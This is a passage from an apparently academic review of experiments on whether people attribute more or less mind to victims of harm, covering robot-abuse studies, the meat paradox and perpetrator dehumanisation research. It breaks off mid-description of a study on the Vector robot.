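Faces threatened with a taser scored slightly lower than faces offered a flower (3.22 against 3.53), though the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .113). One might have expected the threatened faces to score higher, because dyadic completion is supposed to start when people see a wrongdoer. The confidence interval for the effect of the taser compared with the flower ran from −0.76 to 0.18, so the taser is unlikely to have raised the score by much.

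The participants probably understood the pictures. In a follow-up with 28 other people, everyone recognised the weapon and the flower, and 27 interpreted the gestures as malevolent and benevolent respectively. But participants in the main experiment did not strongly condemn the threat to the robot. On a scale from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 7 ("definitely right"), they rated pointing a taser at the human at 2.29 and pointing it at the robot at 3.63, close to neutral. Readers in the experiments by Wieringa and colleagues judged the stabbing of George more harshly than these participants judged the threat to the robot, rating it 2.33 and 2.72 on a similar scale.

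Participants clearly condemned pointing a taser at the human face, but the human scored no higher with the taser than with the flower. Perhaps pointing a taser at a robot didn't seem wrong enough to make people infer a victim, but that wouldn't explain the result for the human.

Küster and Swiderska argue that dyadic completion could still occur in both cases, since a kind gesture has a recipient too. They had already said, when setting out their hypotheses, that dyadic completion predicts no difference between the gestures. But the two gestures would also have similar effects if intentions had no effect at all. A picture without a hand would help to separate these possibilities, because on their account both gestures should raise the score above that of a face alone.

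Their defence also creates a problem for the original experiments. In the harmless stories, Ann's nurse takes care of her and George's caretaker maintains it. If kindness is as effective as cruelty at making people see the recipient as a moral patient, readers of these versions should also have attributed extra mind to Ann and George, leaving little difference between the versions. One could reply that a nurse doing her job is hardly performing a moral act, unlike someone who gives a flower to a person with a burned face. That seems plausible, but then the strength of the moral act matters, and researchers would have to match kind and cruel acts for strength before comparing them.

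*We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* reports an experiment on watching kindness, in which 129 people read a story in Japanese about a relative's broken housework robot. Some read that the relative repaired it, and others that the relative only moved it to the next room. These two groups gave the robot almost the same rating for its capacity to feel pleasure (*p* = .872). The rating rose only among participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves. The result doesn't support the idea that watching a good deed is enough to make people see a mind, but the groups were small, with about 30 people each, and repairing an appliance may not seem especially kind.

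Küster and Swiderska also did an exploratory analysis that adjusted for perceived pain and empathy. The flower then led to reliably higher mind scores than the taser (3.55 against 3.25), and lower dehumanisation statistically accounted for the difference. Malice might therefore slightly reduce the mind people see in a victim, as a theory of dehumanisation would predict. But the adjustment is questionable because participants rated pain and empathy after seeing the picture, and adjusting for reactions to the picture can create a difference between groups that random assignment had made comparable.

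Intention seems to matter more in the written stories, and the injury more in the pictures. Both findings could be correct if people use whatever signs of suffering they have. A visible burn is a direct sign, but readers of a story have to infer suffering, and may do so partly from the attacker's malice. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same burned face and telling some that an attacker caused the burn and others that a kitchen fire did.

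### Videos of people abusing robots

Küster and Swiderska suggested using popular online videos of "robot abuse", which leave less to the imagination than a written story. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel took up the subject in *I saw it on YouTube!* (2020), suggesting that people may humanise robots more when someone abuses them.

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) compared reactions to the mistreatment of more and less human-like robots, and found more empathy for the more human-like ones. Participants' comments give a better idea of what viewers of such videos are thinking. Some treated the damage as an engineering test and were interested in whether a robot could adapt to shorter legs. One concluded that the robot "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Others felt sad for a robot while insisting it had no feelings, and one admitted, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." Some were mainly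 angry at people who would attack something that couldn't fight back.

These comments show that people can pity a robot without believing that it has a mind. If asked to rate the robot's capacity for pain, the viewer who felt irrationally bad might choose 1, because they don't believe it can feel, or 2 or 3, because it seemed for a moment as though it could. If many participants in the rating experiments were in this position, a rise of a few tenths of a point could come from an uneasy feeling that they would reject on reflection. But we can't tell from the comments whether harm increased the mind anyone saw, because we don't know how the same viewers would have described an undamaged robot.

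Other reactions to abused robots are similarly ambiguous. In two experiments in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, videos of a robot in a harmful situation made viewers like it more to the extent that they felt empathy, although some negative effect remained. But viewers can like a robot more without attributing feelings to it. Küster and Swiderska cite research in which people became physiologically aroused when they watched someone mistreat a robot. Arousal is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but it doesn't necessarily show that people attribute a mind to the robot, since they might also flinch when someone smashes a violin.

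When someone beheaded hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in Philadelphia in 2015, many people expressed sympathy on social media. Some may have thought it had suffered. Others may have been sorry to see a charming project end, or disappointed that a stranger would do such a thing.

### What stories and pictures leave out

Because the researchers assign the versions at random, a difference in ratings shows that something in the harmful version changed people's answers, but not which part. Ann's story contains a greedy nurse, a will and a slow death, and any of these might affect how readers see her. Adding participants makes the estimate for that story more precise, but to show that the result holds for other stories, researchers would need to test a range of patients, attackers and injuries.

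Stories and pictures also have different weaknesses. A writer can state exactly why a caretaker stabbed a robot, but readers may imagine a torn rubber panel on a robot and a bleeding wound on a human. Küster and Swiderska could give both faces the same burn, but their participants had to guess how it got there. Someone who saw a taser pointed at an unburned face might think the harm could still be prevented. Adding a written explanation to the picture would solve part of this problem.

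Ward hopes that the harm-made mind can help explain why people disagree about the minds of fetuses, comatose patients and laboratory rats. People who see these beings as victims may attribute more mind to them than people who don't. The experiments make this plausible, but they measure how people respond to a fictional character they have just read about. People who argue about abortion or animal research have often held their convictions for years, and those convictions may affect which beings they see as victims.

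Participants who read about the harm also can't intervene. Someone in George's laboratory could take away the scalpel or report the caretaker. If they did neither, they might feel partly responsible, and they could excuse themselves by deciding that robots can't feel pain.

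## Experiments with people who benefit from the harm

Psychologists have studied people who benefit from harm mainly by studying meat eaters, because most people eat meat and researchers can serve it in an experiment. Meat eaters who condemn the slaughter of cows have to ask why they keep paying for it, whereas readers of the story about George the robot can condemn his caretaker without questioning their own behavior.

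Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian named the clash between liking animals and liking meat the "meat paradox" in 2010, according to *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011) illustrated the paradox with figures from the United States, where people slaughtered about nine billion land animals a year, while 39% of households owned a dog and pet owners spent $43 billion a year on their animals.

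### Eating beef, then judging a cow

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, asked participants to eat either dried beef or dried nuts. They then asked them how obliged they felt to show moral concern for animals in general, and had them judge a cow's moral status and mental states. Participants who had eaten beef felt less obliged and gave the cow a lower moral status.

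Eating beef directly lowered only the two moral ratings, and its effect on the mental states participants attributed to the cow was indirect. Participants may have first decided that a cow deserves less concern and then seen less mind in it, whereas the dissonance account puts the change in perceived mind first. A mediation analysis can't show which change came first, so this experiment is better evidence that eating meat reduces moral concern than that it reduces mind attribution.

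The participants had also finished eating by the time they judged the cow, so they had no upcoming meal to justify, although some may have wanted to justify the one they had just eaten. The taste of beef could also have led them to think of cows as food, even if they felt no guilt.

### Animals people eat and animals they don't

In Bastian and colleagues' survey of 32 animals, the more edible animals got lower mind ratings, but the sample was only 63 psychology students after the researchers excluded eight vegetarians. Jacobs and colleagues repeated the survey with 959 American meat eaters, each of whom rated eight of the animals, and got almost the same results. Mind ratings correlated at −0.45 with willingness to eat the animal, at 0.80 with feeling bad about eating it and at 0.83 with thinking it wrong to eat the animal. Each correlation was 0.03 stronger than in the original survey.

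These correlations compare animals, after averaging each animal's ratings over everyone who rated it. Jacobs and colleagues also compared people, by averaging each person's ratings over the animals they saw, and the correlation between mind and willingness to eat shrank to −0.06. People broadly agree on which animals have more of a mind and on which they would rather not eat, but someone who attributes a lot of mind to animals in general is hardly any less willing to eat them. This counts against the idea that individuals adjust their view of animal minds to suit their appetites, but doesn't refute it. People also use rating scales differently, and those who give high ratings on every question would hide a negative correlation.

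The survey also cannot show whether people see little mind in prawns because they eat them, or eat them without qualms because they see little mind in them.

Florian Lange, a peer reviewer of the replication, asked whether the correlation might be an artefact of the list of animals, and whether 30 invertebrates would produce the same result (reviews published in Chambers, 2024, *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"*). Jacobs and colleagues concede that the correlation may not hold for every set of animals, since Possidónio and others found no such correlation in 2019 with a list made up largely of mammals and birds.

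### Bound for the abattoir

The abattoir experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose which animal to describe as bound for slaughter. The 66 students read that one animal would go on grazing and the other would be "killed, butchered, and sent to supermarkets as meat products for humans".

Jacobs and colleagues repeated this experiment with the same 959 people as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the methods and planned analysis before anyone collects data. The average rating fell from 4.81 for the animal staying on the farm to 4.66 for the one going to the abattoir. The average would fall by the same amount if 15 in 100 people lowered their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs. "Denial" is a strong word for this, since the average rating for the animal going to the abattoir was still above the midpoint of the scale.

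They report an effect of *d* = 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.37, against 0.40 in the original. These figures are not comparable with the *d* of 0.38 from *The Harm-Made Mind*, where separate groups read separate versions. Here everyone rated both animals, and the researchers divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{change}}}{SD_{\text{change}}} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{9.36}{\sqrt{959}} \approx 0.30$$

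Most people gave the two animals similar ratings, so the changes between ratings varied much less (a standard deviation of about 0.5) than the ratings did (about 1.0). Dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings, as one would for separate groups, reduces the effect to about 0.15 in the replication and about 0.26 in the original study. The last column of the table below uses this method. The table includes two experiments by Tan and colleagues, who recruited American meat eaters online and showed them a cow or a pig.

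| Raters and materials | No slaughter | Slaughter | Fall | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, 66 meat eaters, text | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 959 meat eaters, text | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, 2018 plan, text and slaughter picture | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, 2019 plan, text only | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
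| Tan and colleagues, 2019 plan, text and slaughter picture | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The effect looks real but small, and the order of the questions doesn't seem to explain it. Bastian and colleagues always showed the grazing animal first, and Jacobs and colleagues kept that order, so a tendency to give lower ratings the second time people fill in a questionnaire could have looked like mind denial. But Tan and colleagues varied the order in their 2018 experiment, found that it made no difference, and still saw ratings fall.

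In their 2019 experiment, the text alone, which was closest to the original, did not reliably reduce the mind people attributed to the animals (*p* = .32), but a picture of the slaughter did (*p* = .03). They suggest that a reminder has to be vivid enough to make people feel the conflict. However, the two effects did not differ reliably (*p* = .15), and only about 115 people saw each version. The replication, with eight times as many people, found a clear effect of text alone. Tan and colleagues had also reworded the question so that people rated "cows" or "pigs" in general, and a story about one cow may do little to change people's view of all cows.

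### What vegetarians do

A study of only meat eaters can't show that wanting to eat meat causes the fall in attributed mind. Perhaps people who don't eat meat would also see less mind in an animal after reading that it will become a supermarket product. To test for a motive, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't, or change how strong it is.

Bastian and colleagues reported the first kind of comparison in a footnote. They gave the abattoir questionnaire to 57 vegetarian students, who rated the grazing animal at 5.06 and the one bound for slaughter at 5.07. This fits the dissonance account, since vegetarians have no meat-eating to justify. But the researchers recruited the vegetarians near a vegetarian restaurant on campus, and they were about four years older on average than the meat eaters. The paper also includes no formal test of whether the two groups responded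 differently. Vegetarians also don't think of a cow as food, so their similar ratings for the two animals fit an explanation based on food categories just as well as one based on guilt.

Before anyone mentioned slaughter, vegetarians rated the animals' minds 0.76 points higher than meat eaters did. That gap is more than three times the 0.22-point fall caused by the text about the abattoir. Bastian and colleagues suggest that dissonance over a lifetime can change how people habitually see the animals they eat, until eating them causes little discomfort. If so, most of the denial happened long before the experiment. But people who see more mind in cows may also be more likely to give up beef, which would produce the same gap.

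Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, registered a plan to repeat the abattoir experiment and test their prediction that the effect is stronger in people who eat meat. This would be a much better comparison than the one in the footnote, but they don't seem to have published a result.

Memory tests avoid some of the problems with rating scales, because a memory is either right or wrong. Leach, Sutton and colleagues ran nine such experiments with 3,162 people. Soon after reading about companion animals such as dogs, meat eaters remembered more of the information that implied a mind than of the information that implied no mind. They showed no such bias for food animals such as pigs, while vegetarians and vegans showed it consistently. This difference between the groups doesn't depend on what people are willing to report,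 but it is weaker evidence for denial. The meat eaters seem not to have favored pigs in the way they favored dogs, and nobody in the comparison had just learned that a pig would be harmed.

However, Ben De Groeve, another reviewer whose comments Chambers published, cites a 2023 finding from Leach's group that meat eaters and vegetarians underestimate animal minds to much the same extent. He found this somewhat surprising because vegetarians might be expected to overestimate animal minds to strengthen the case for concern for animals.

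### Expecting to eat the meat

Vegetarians and meat eaters differ in many ways besides diet. In their third study, Bastian and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting only people willing to eat meat and randomly assigning some to expect to eat it within minutes. This is the most direct test of dissonance in the research on meat, and Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat it.

The students thought they had signed up for research on consumer behaviour. They first rated the mind of a cow or a sheep for what seemed to be a separate pilot study. About 20 minutes later, the experimenters showed them a list of foods, some meat, and explained that anyone who continued would have to eat whichever food they were given. Those who objected could instead cross out every letter *e* in a passage. The researchers made this alternative dull so that people would stay and feel that they had chosen to. Eight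 of the 128 students left.

The remaining 120 students wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. A bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat with rosemary and garlic were on the table in front of them. Half expected to taste the meat and the other half an apple. Each student had written about the animal they hadn't rated earlier, and they rated it while the experimenters fetched plates and cutlery.

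| Expected food | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4.40 | 4.38 | −0.02 |
| Beef or lamb | 4.31 | 4.03 | −0.28 |

The changes differed reliably between the groups (*p* = .009). Both groups normally ate meat, wrote the same essay and sat in front of the same roast, so neither the description of the animal nor a reminder of the slaughter can explain the difference. No student guessed the purpose of the experiment.

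The apple group's result is slightly puzzling, because these meat eaters had just spent time thinking about meat production, and in the abattoir experiment a short text on that subject was enough to lower ratings. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the essay writers could leave out words like "butchered", and that being told they would get an apple gave them a momentary escape. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

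If mind denial relieves discomfort, people who deny more should also feel better. The students who expected meat reported slightly more negative feelings than those who expected an apple (2.03 against 1.84), but the difference was well within chance (*p* = .321). Within the whole sample, a larger fall in mind ratings went with less negative feeling (a correlation of −0.19), and the indirect effect was statistically significant. Expecting meat lowered mind ratings by about 0.26 points more than expecting an apple, and each point of lowering went with 0.45 points less negative feeling. The pieces then add up roughly as follows:

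$$\underbrace{0.19}_{\text{total}} \approx \underbrace{0.31}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.26 \times (-0.45)}_{\text{indirect, about } -0.12}$$

On this reading, the prospect of eating meat made people feel worse, and seeing less mind in the animal offset part of that. Bastian and colleagues argue that nobody should expect an overall effect on mood, because the students could deny the animal's mind before reporting how they felt. The argument is sound, but it means that nobody observed the discomfort that is supposed to start the process. Students who were in a bad mood for other reasons might also have dwelt on the animal's suffering and kept their ratings of its mind high. Asking half the students about their mood before they rated the animal would have helped.

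Later evidence on this point is mixed. People who denied more mind did not feel reliably better in the 2018 experiment by Tan and colleagues (*p* = .068), but they did in the 2019 experiment (*p* = .002).

### The food label without the meal

Bratanova and colleagues asked whether the word "food" could lower ratings by itself, in people with nothing to gain. They told 80 Americans about Bennett's tree kangaroo, an animal in Papua New Guinea that they were unlikely ever to eat. One group read only about the animal. Another read that storms often knock it out of trees and kill it. A third read that local people collect and cook kangaroos killed by storms, and a fourth read that local people hunt and cook them.

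Participants then rated how much a tree kangaroo would suffer if harmed, on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who read that people eat it gave lower ratings, whether the storm or the hunters had killed it (*p* = .844 for the difference between the two). Death in a storm without cooking had no reliable effect (*p* = .761). The researchers argue that once people think of an animal as food, they focus on its taste and tenderness and overlook its capacity to suffer. A sentence-completion task about the kangaroo supports this: participants who had read about cooking mentioned food-related features 1.65 times on average, compared with 0.03 times for the others.

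These readers were observers, and they still saw less capacity for suffering in the victim, which dissonance can't easily explain. The result also supports the suspicion that the abattoir text lowers ratings partly by labelling the animal as food. The tasting experiment is less open to this objection, because both groups wrote about meat. But students who were about to taste the roast may have thought more about its flavour than students who were waiting for an apple. Counting the food words in their essays would have been an easy way to check.

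The groups in the kangaroo experiment had about 20 people each, so a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations would usually have gone undetected. It is therefore risky to conclude that hunting adds nothing. Also, no group read that people kill the kangaroo and leave it to rot, so the experiment doesn't show how readers respond to deliberate killing when the animal isn't eaten.

### Which meat eaters deny more

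A motive should be stronger in some people than in others. Tan and colleagues had participants choose a meat dish to cook in the coming week, and two of them could actually be reimbursed. The researchers then looked for traits that predicted how far participants' ratings fell after the reminder of slaughter.

The most telling result concerned people's commitment to eating meat. In the 2019 experiment, mind ratings fell among people with average or high commitment but did not change among people with low commitment, as dissonance theory predicts. But the 2018 experiment showed no reliable difference of this kind (*p* = .220). Committed meat eaters may also be the people who most readily think of a cow as food, which could be another explanation for the 2019 result.

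Empathy, compassion and a feeling of solidarity with animals made no reliable difference to how far the reminder lowered people's ratings of animal minds, though people high in these traits mostly gave higher ratings to begin with. Tan and colleagues suggest that these people may stay conflicted, or deal with the conflict in some other way. Unless that explanation is right, the result counts against the prediction that people who care more about animals will deny animals' minds more.

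The personality results are harder to trust. In 2018, people low in intellect (roughly, an interest in ideas) and people whose moods swing easily denied more mind. Tan and colleagues predicted that both findings would recur in 2019, but neither did. Instead, people low in openness to experience and people who were bad at managing their emotions denied more mind. The researchers tested more than 30 traits and sub-traits in each experiment without correcting for the number of tests. In 2019 only three reached significance, when one or two would be expected by chance. Direct measures of tolerance for ambiguity did not predict denial in either year, although the traits linked to denial in the two years are similar and could all reflect difficulty tolerating conflict.

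### The doomed cow and the stabbed robot

The abattoir text and the story about George differ in at least seven ways, and the experiments on meat separate only some of them.

| Feature | Abattoir text | Robot story | Closest test among the meat studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline mind | Middling | Low | None |
| Villain | None | A spiteful caretaker | None; Bratanova and colleagues compared hunters with a storm |
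| Visible suffering | Healthy animal in the picture | Injury in words, no picture | Tan and colleagues added a slaughter picture |
| Timing | Still to come | Already happening, repeatedly | None on its own |
| Rater's own gain | Meat | Nothing | Bastian and colleagues varied the expected food |
| Label | Food | Robot with emotions | Bratanova and colleagues added or removed cooking |
| Comparison | Same person rates both animals | Separate groups | None |

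Researchers have best isolated the effect of the rater's own gain, although in a single experiment with 120 students. The effect of the food label is the next best isolated. Each lowered ratings when the harm stayed the same, so both probably contribute to the abattoir result, but nobody has measured how much of the drop each caused.

The pictures that Tan and colleagues used only partly isolate the effect of visible suffering, because the timing also differed. The animal shown with text alone was about to be slaughtered, whereas the animal in the slaughter picture was already being slaughtered. Even with this confound, the direction of the result is informative. Observers attributed more mind to a pictured face when it had a burn, but meat eaters' ratings were lower with the slaughter picture. If seeing an injury always made people attribute more mind to the victim, the slaughter picture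 should at least have made the drop in ratings smaller.

Timing could also matter if participants confuse the capacity for pain with being in pain. They would have no reason to raise the rating of a cow on its way to the abattoir, because it isn't in pain yet, but they would have a reason when they read that a scalpel is going into George's sensors. If researchers described the stabbing as planned for the following week, part of the contrast between the two literatures might disappear.

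The largest gap is that none of these experiments shows meat eaters an act they would recognise as cruel. The abattoir text doesn't mention a person, and the hunters in Papua New Guinea hunt for food. The experiments therefore don't test whether dyadic completion still occurs in people who gain from the harm. Researchers could add a slaughterman who beats the cow out of spite to the tasting experiment, and compare students who expect to eat beef with students who expect to eat an apple. The result might be hard to interpret, because the students expecting beef could admit that the cow suffered, blame the slaughterman, and eat the beef without guilt.

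## Studies of people who do the harm themselves

A person who beats a cow can't blame someone else for its pain, so perpetrators should have an even stronger motive than beneficiaries to deny a victim's mind, at least if they think of themselves as decent and can't undo what they did. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to hurt a victim and others to do something harmless, then ask both groups about the victim's mind. Psychologists came fairly close with human victims in the 1960s, but mostly asked how much people liked the victim. With robots, they have mostly asked the reverse question of whether people who see less mind in a robot treat it worse.

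### Insults and electric shocks

In 1960, Keith Davis and Edward Jones had students watch an interview with another student and then tell him that he seemed shallow, untrustworthy and dull. Only some of the students felt free to refuse, and only some expected to meet him afterwards, when they could explain that they hadn't meant it. The students lowered their opinion of him most when they had chosen to insult him and expected no chance to take it back.

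All of these students delivered the insult, so the insult alone can't explain the difference. Students without a choice could tell themselves they had only followed instructions, and students who expected a meeting could plan to apologise. The rest had hurt a stranger for no good reason, and they could feel better by deciding that he really was dull.

David Glass tested the role of self-esteem in 1964. He gave students false results from a personality test, which made them think better or worse of themselves, and then had them give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Liking for the victim fell mainly among students who thought well of themselves and felt free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts this, because hurting someone conflicts more with a good opinion of oneself than with a poor one.

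These experiments are good evidence that people think worse of someone they have chosen to hurt, but not that they attribute less mind to that person. You can dislike someone and still believe they feel pain as much as you do. Some of the insults even imply a capable mind, since an untrustworthy person must be able to plan and deceive.

Disliking the victim may also make mind denial unnecessary. A student who excuses giving an electric shock by deciding that the victim is unpleasant doesn't need to decide that the victim can't feel it. It is harder to find fault with a cow's character, so people who harm animals may have more reason to deny their minds. People who harm robots could do either, since they can resent a robot for making mistakes or taking jobs, or decide that it feels nothing.

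### Killings by one's own side

In 2006, Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla used a measure closer to mind attribution. They examined whether people attributed uniquely human emotions to victims their own group had killed. In one experiment, humans had killed fictional extraterrestrials. In the others, the killers were British colonists in Australia for British participants, and white settlers in America for white American participants. Participants reminded of their group's responsibility attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims.

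Psychologists call this infrahumanisation, which means seeing another group as somewhat less human than one's own. The usual test compares emotions that people think only humans have, such as hope and remorse, with emotions they think animals share, such as fear. A participant could therefore attribute less remorse to the victims without doubting that they felt pain or terror when they died. The result is evidence of mind denial for only some of the capacities in a typical mind score.

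None of these participants had killed anyone. They shared a nationality or an ancestry with the killers, and some of them also benefited, since white Americans live on land that settlers took. This puts them somewhere between perpetrators and beneficiaries. They can also excuse themselves by saying they weren't born yet, which a real perpetrator can't do. People who had personally done the killing might show stronger denial, but they also know much more about how their victims behaved, and it may be harder to deny that someone felt hope if you heard them pleading.

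### Whether denial comes before the harm

When a perpetrator sees little mind in a victim, that view may be a result of the harm or a cause of it. Studies of real perpetrators usually can't distinguish the two. In 2005, Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo reported that prison staff who carried out executions were more inclined to attribute subhuman qualities to condemned inmates than staff who comforted the inmates and their families. Taking part in executions may have changed how the executioners saw the inmates, but nobody assigned the jobs at random, so they may have already seen inmates this way.

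In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested whether denying that people have minds leads to harming them. They asked students to supervise a group of decision-makers and punish bad decisions with electric shocks, choosing an intensity from 1 to 10. The shocks were not real. Beforehand, some students overheard an assistant describe the group as perceptive and understanding, while others heard it called an animalistic, rotten bunch. Students who heard the group called animalistic gave stronger shocks.

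The researchers chose at random who heard which description, so the description caused the harsher punishment. It is less clear that the students thought the group lacked minds. "Rotten" is a moral judgment, and the students may have thought that bad people deserved stronger shocks. That would mean they saw the group as having vicious minds rather than lacking minds.

In 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham distinguished instrumental violence, in which someone harms a victim to gain something, from moral violence, in which someone harms a victim they believe deserves it. In their experiments, dehumanising language made participants more willing to harm a stranger for money, but no more willing to harm a stranger for behaving immorally.

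Rai and his co-authors also tested whether imagining harming a stranger changes how much humanity people attribute to him. Participants who imagined harming a stranger for money spontaneously attributed less humanity to that stranger, while those who imagined harming a stranger for immoral behaviour did not. When the stranger started out low in humanity, participants who imagined punishing him for immoral behaviour attributed more humanity to him. Rai and his co-authors argue that people who punish on moral grounds want a victim who can deserve blame, feel pain and understand why it is happening.

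The predictions of cognitive dissonance and dyadic completion both depend on the perpetrator seeing the harm as wrong. The people who imagined harming a stranger for money fit that description, and they denied the stranger's humanity, as dissonance theory predicts. Those who imagined inflicting a deserved punishment had no wrong to excuse, and they had a different reason to attribute a mind, because the punishment would make no sense without one. So the perpetrator's motive can change the direction of the effect even when the injury is the same. But the participants only imagined the harm, and people do not always predict accurately how they would react to actually doing it.

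### The argument that cruelty presupposes a mind

Some critics think that psychologists have exaggerated the part that mind denial plays in violence. The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom have both argued that much cruelty depends on recognising the victim as human. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People who humiliate or take revenge on someone want the victim to feel it.
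2. A victim can feel humiliated only if it has a mind, and in most cases a fairly sophisticated one.
3. So people who do these things must believe that their victims have minds.

In Vienna in 1938, crowds forced Jews to scrub the streets and jeered at them. The crowds wanted to degrade people who had been their equals, so they must have believed that those people could feel degraded.

The argument is convincing for humiliation and revenge, but much violence doesn't require the victim to feel anything. A clerk who schedules deportation trains, for example, probably finds his job easier if he doesn't think about what the passengers feel. Perpetrators can also deny some of a victim's mental capacities while relying on others. A torturer needs his victim to feel pain and fear, but can still think the victim is incapable of love or grief.

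In 2022, Alexander Landry and colleagues examined how Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945 described the minds of Jews. They counted words for mental states in the texts, separating experience from agency. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists increasingly denied Jews the capacity for human mental experience. After the Holocaust began, they attributed more agency to Jews. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists were by then demonising Jews, portraying them as enemies who were very good at planning and had a subhuman moral character.

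This supports only part of the argument about cruelty. Before the Holocaust, propaganda dwelt less and less on the victims' capacity for feeling as persecution got worse, though one might expect the opposite if perpetrators mainly wanted victims who could suffer. The later emphasis on agency fits the idea that people attribute a mind to a victim they blame, as in the experiments on moral violence. This shift might not have shown up in a single mind score.

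The timing doesn't settle whether denial caused the violence. The Nazis had been boycotting, dispossessing and assaulting Jews since 1933, so the propaganda of the late 1930s came after a lot of harm as well as before much worse. Germany also invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, around the time the mass killings began, and wartime propagandists have other reasons to describe an enemy as cunning. They also wrote to persuade, so we can't tell from their words what they believed, let alone what the men who did the shooting believed. Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive, which seems right.

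### Bullying robots

Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *Pay Them No Mind*, see a paradox in robot bullying, because people have to attribute some mind to a robot to bully it, yet the same attribution should make them think it deserves protection. They describe interviews with children who had abused a humanoid robot called Robovie in a shopping mall. Most of the children thought Robovie was more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings.

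These children attacked the robot without being told to. But the researchers interviewed them after the abuse and had no comparable answers from children who left Robovie alone, so we can't tell whether the abusers saw more or less mind in it than other children did. Their answers do show that a child can think of a robot as humanlike and still hit it.

Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, let adults talk to a virtual robot and be as rude to it as they liked. The less mind participants attributed to the robot, the more abusive their responses were. Making some participants feel powerful, which leads people to dehumanise other people, did not reduce the mind they attributed to the robot. The robot's humanlike appearance did not predict aggression, so the mind people attributed to it seems to have mattered more than its looks.

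The researchers did not randomly assign people to abuse the robot or to see less mind in it. The correlation could therefore mean that seeing little mind makes people ruder, or that rude people excuse themselves afterwards by seeing less mind in the robot. A third factor could also cause both. Someone who thinks the study is silly, for example, might type insults for fun and rate the robot's mind low.

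In a follow-up at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 217 people taught a small humanoid robot called Nao to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. There were 143 who took part online with an animated Nao and 74 who sat across a table from a real one. After each answer, the participant set the robot's energy supply between 0 and 100. Lower settings dimmed its lights and slurred its speech. The researchers treated lower settings after wrong answers as harsher punishment. Participants rated the robot's capacity to think and feel only after the lessons.

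Before the lessons, everyone watched a video about robots. For some participants, it ended with 20 seconds of warnings about robots taking jobs and the dangers of artificial intelligence. The researchers also made some participants teachers, who decided which answers were right, and others assistants, who had to accept the answers they received. Among the assistants, the relationship between attributed mind and energy depended on the video:

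$$\text{slope} = 39.82 - 67.44 \times W$$

Here *W* is 1 for people who saw the warnings and 0 for people who didn't, and the slope is the difference in energy between the lowest and highest possible mind ratings. Each extra tenth of the mind scale went with about 4 more points of energy without the warnings and about 2.8 fewer points with them. People who saw more of a mind in the robot treated it better in one case and worse in the other. Among the teachers who saw the warnings, the mind rating was almost unrelated to punishment.

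The researchers suggest that people who worry about robots see a robot as more dangerous if it can think. Such a robot would resemble the demonised enemy in Nazi propaganda, whose mind is a reason to attack him. However, people who saw the warnings didn't report feeling more threatened by robots, so it is unclear what the video changed. The mind score also combined ratings of thinking and feeling. If the researchers' explanation is correct, the reversal should come from the ratings of thinking, which would be worth checking separately.

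Participants rated the robot's mind after punishing it, so harsh punishment could have changed their ratings. There is one small reason to doubt that it did. Participants generally punished the animated robot more harshly than the real one, but attributed about the same amount of mind to both. If punishing a robot lowers the mind people see in it, the animated robot should have scored lower. This comparison is weak because the two groups came from different places and the presence of a real robot might affect the ratings in other ways.

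The other reason concerns what the participants saw. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) contrasts the link between low mind attribution and verbal abuse with the idea that people infer a mind when they see a robot suffer. If that second effect dominated, harsh punishers of the Nao should have attributed more mind to it, because its voice slurred more and it appeared to suffer more. Among assistants who hadn't seen the warnings, harsh punishers attributed less mind to it. The simplest explanation is that people who already thought the robot was mindless saw no reason to spare it, though some may have denied its mind to excuse themselves.

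### Telling people that the robot has a mind

To test whether attributing a mind to a robot affects how people treat it, researchers have to vary how much mind people attribute to it. Keijsers and colleagues did this with Vector, a toy-sized home robot that chirps, explores the table and makes facial expressions with its eyes. They randomly assigned 67 people to one of two introductions. They told one group that Vector was aware of its surroundings, proud of its past demonstrations and a little nervous about its first experiment. They told the other group that Vector only appears to be conscious and, "being a robot, it did not feel excited or nervous".

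In a pilot study with 51 other people, the introduction that described the entity as having a mind raised the average mind score from 1.90 to 2.64 on a five-point scale. This increase of about 0.8 standard deviations is large for a paragraph of text, but the higher average is still below the midpoint.

Each participant in the main experiment then spent ten minutes with Vector. The instructions included calling it a bad robot, holding it in the air and shaking it violently upside down. Afterwards, participants chose one of four reviews of Vector to display next to it at an open day. All four were positive, but two were condescending, and the researchers counted choosing either of those two as humiliating the robot.

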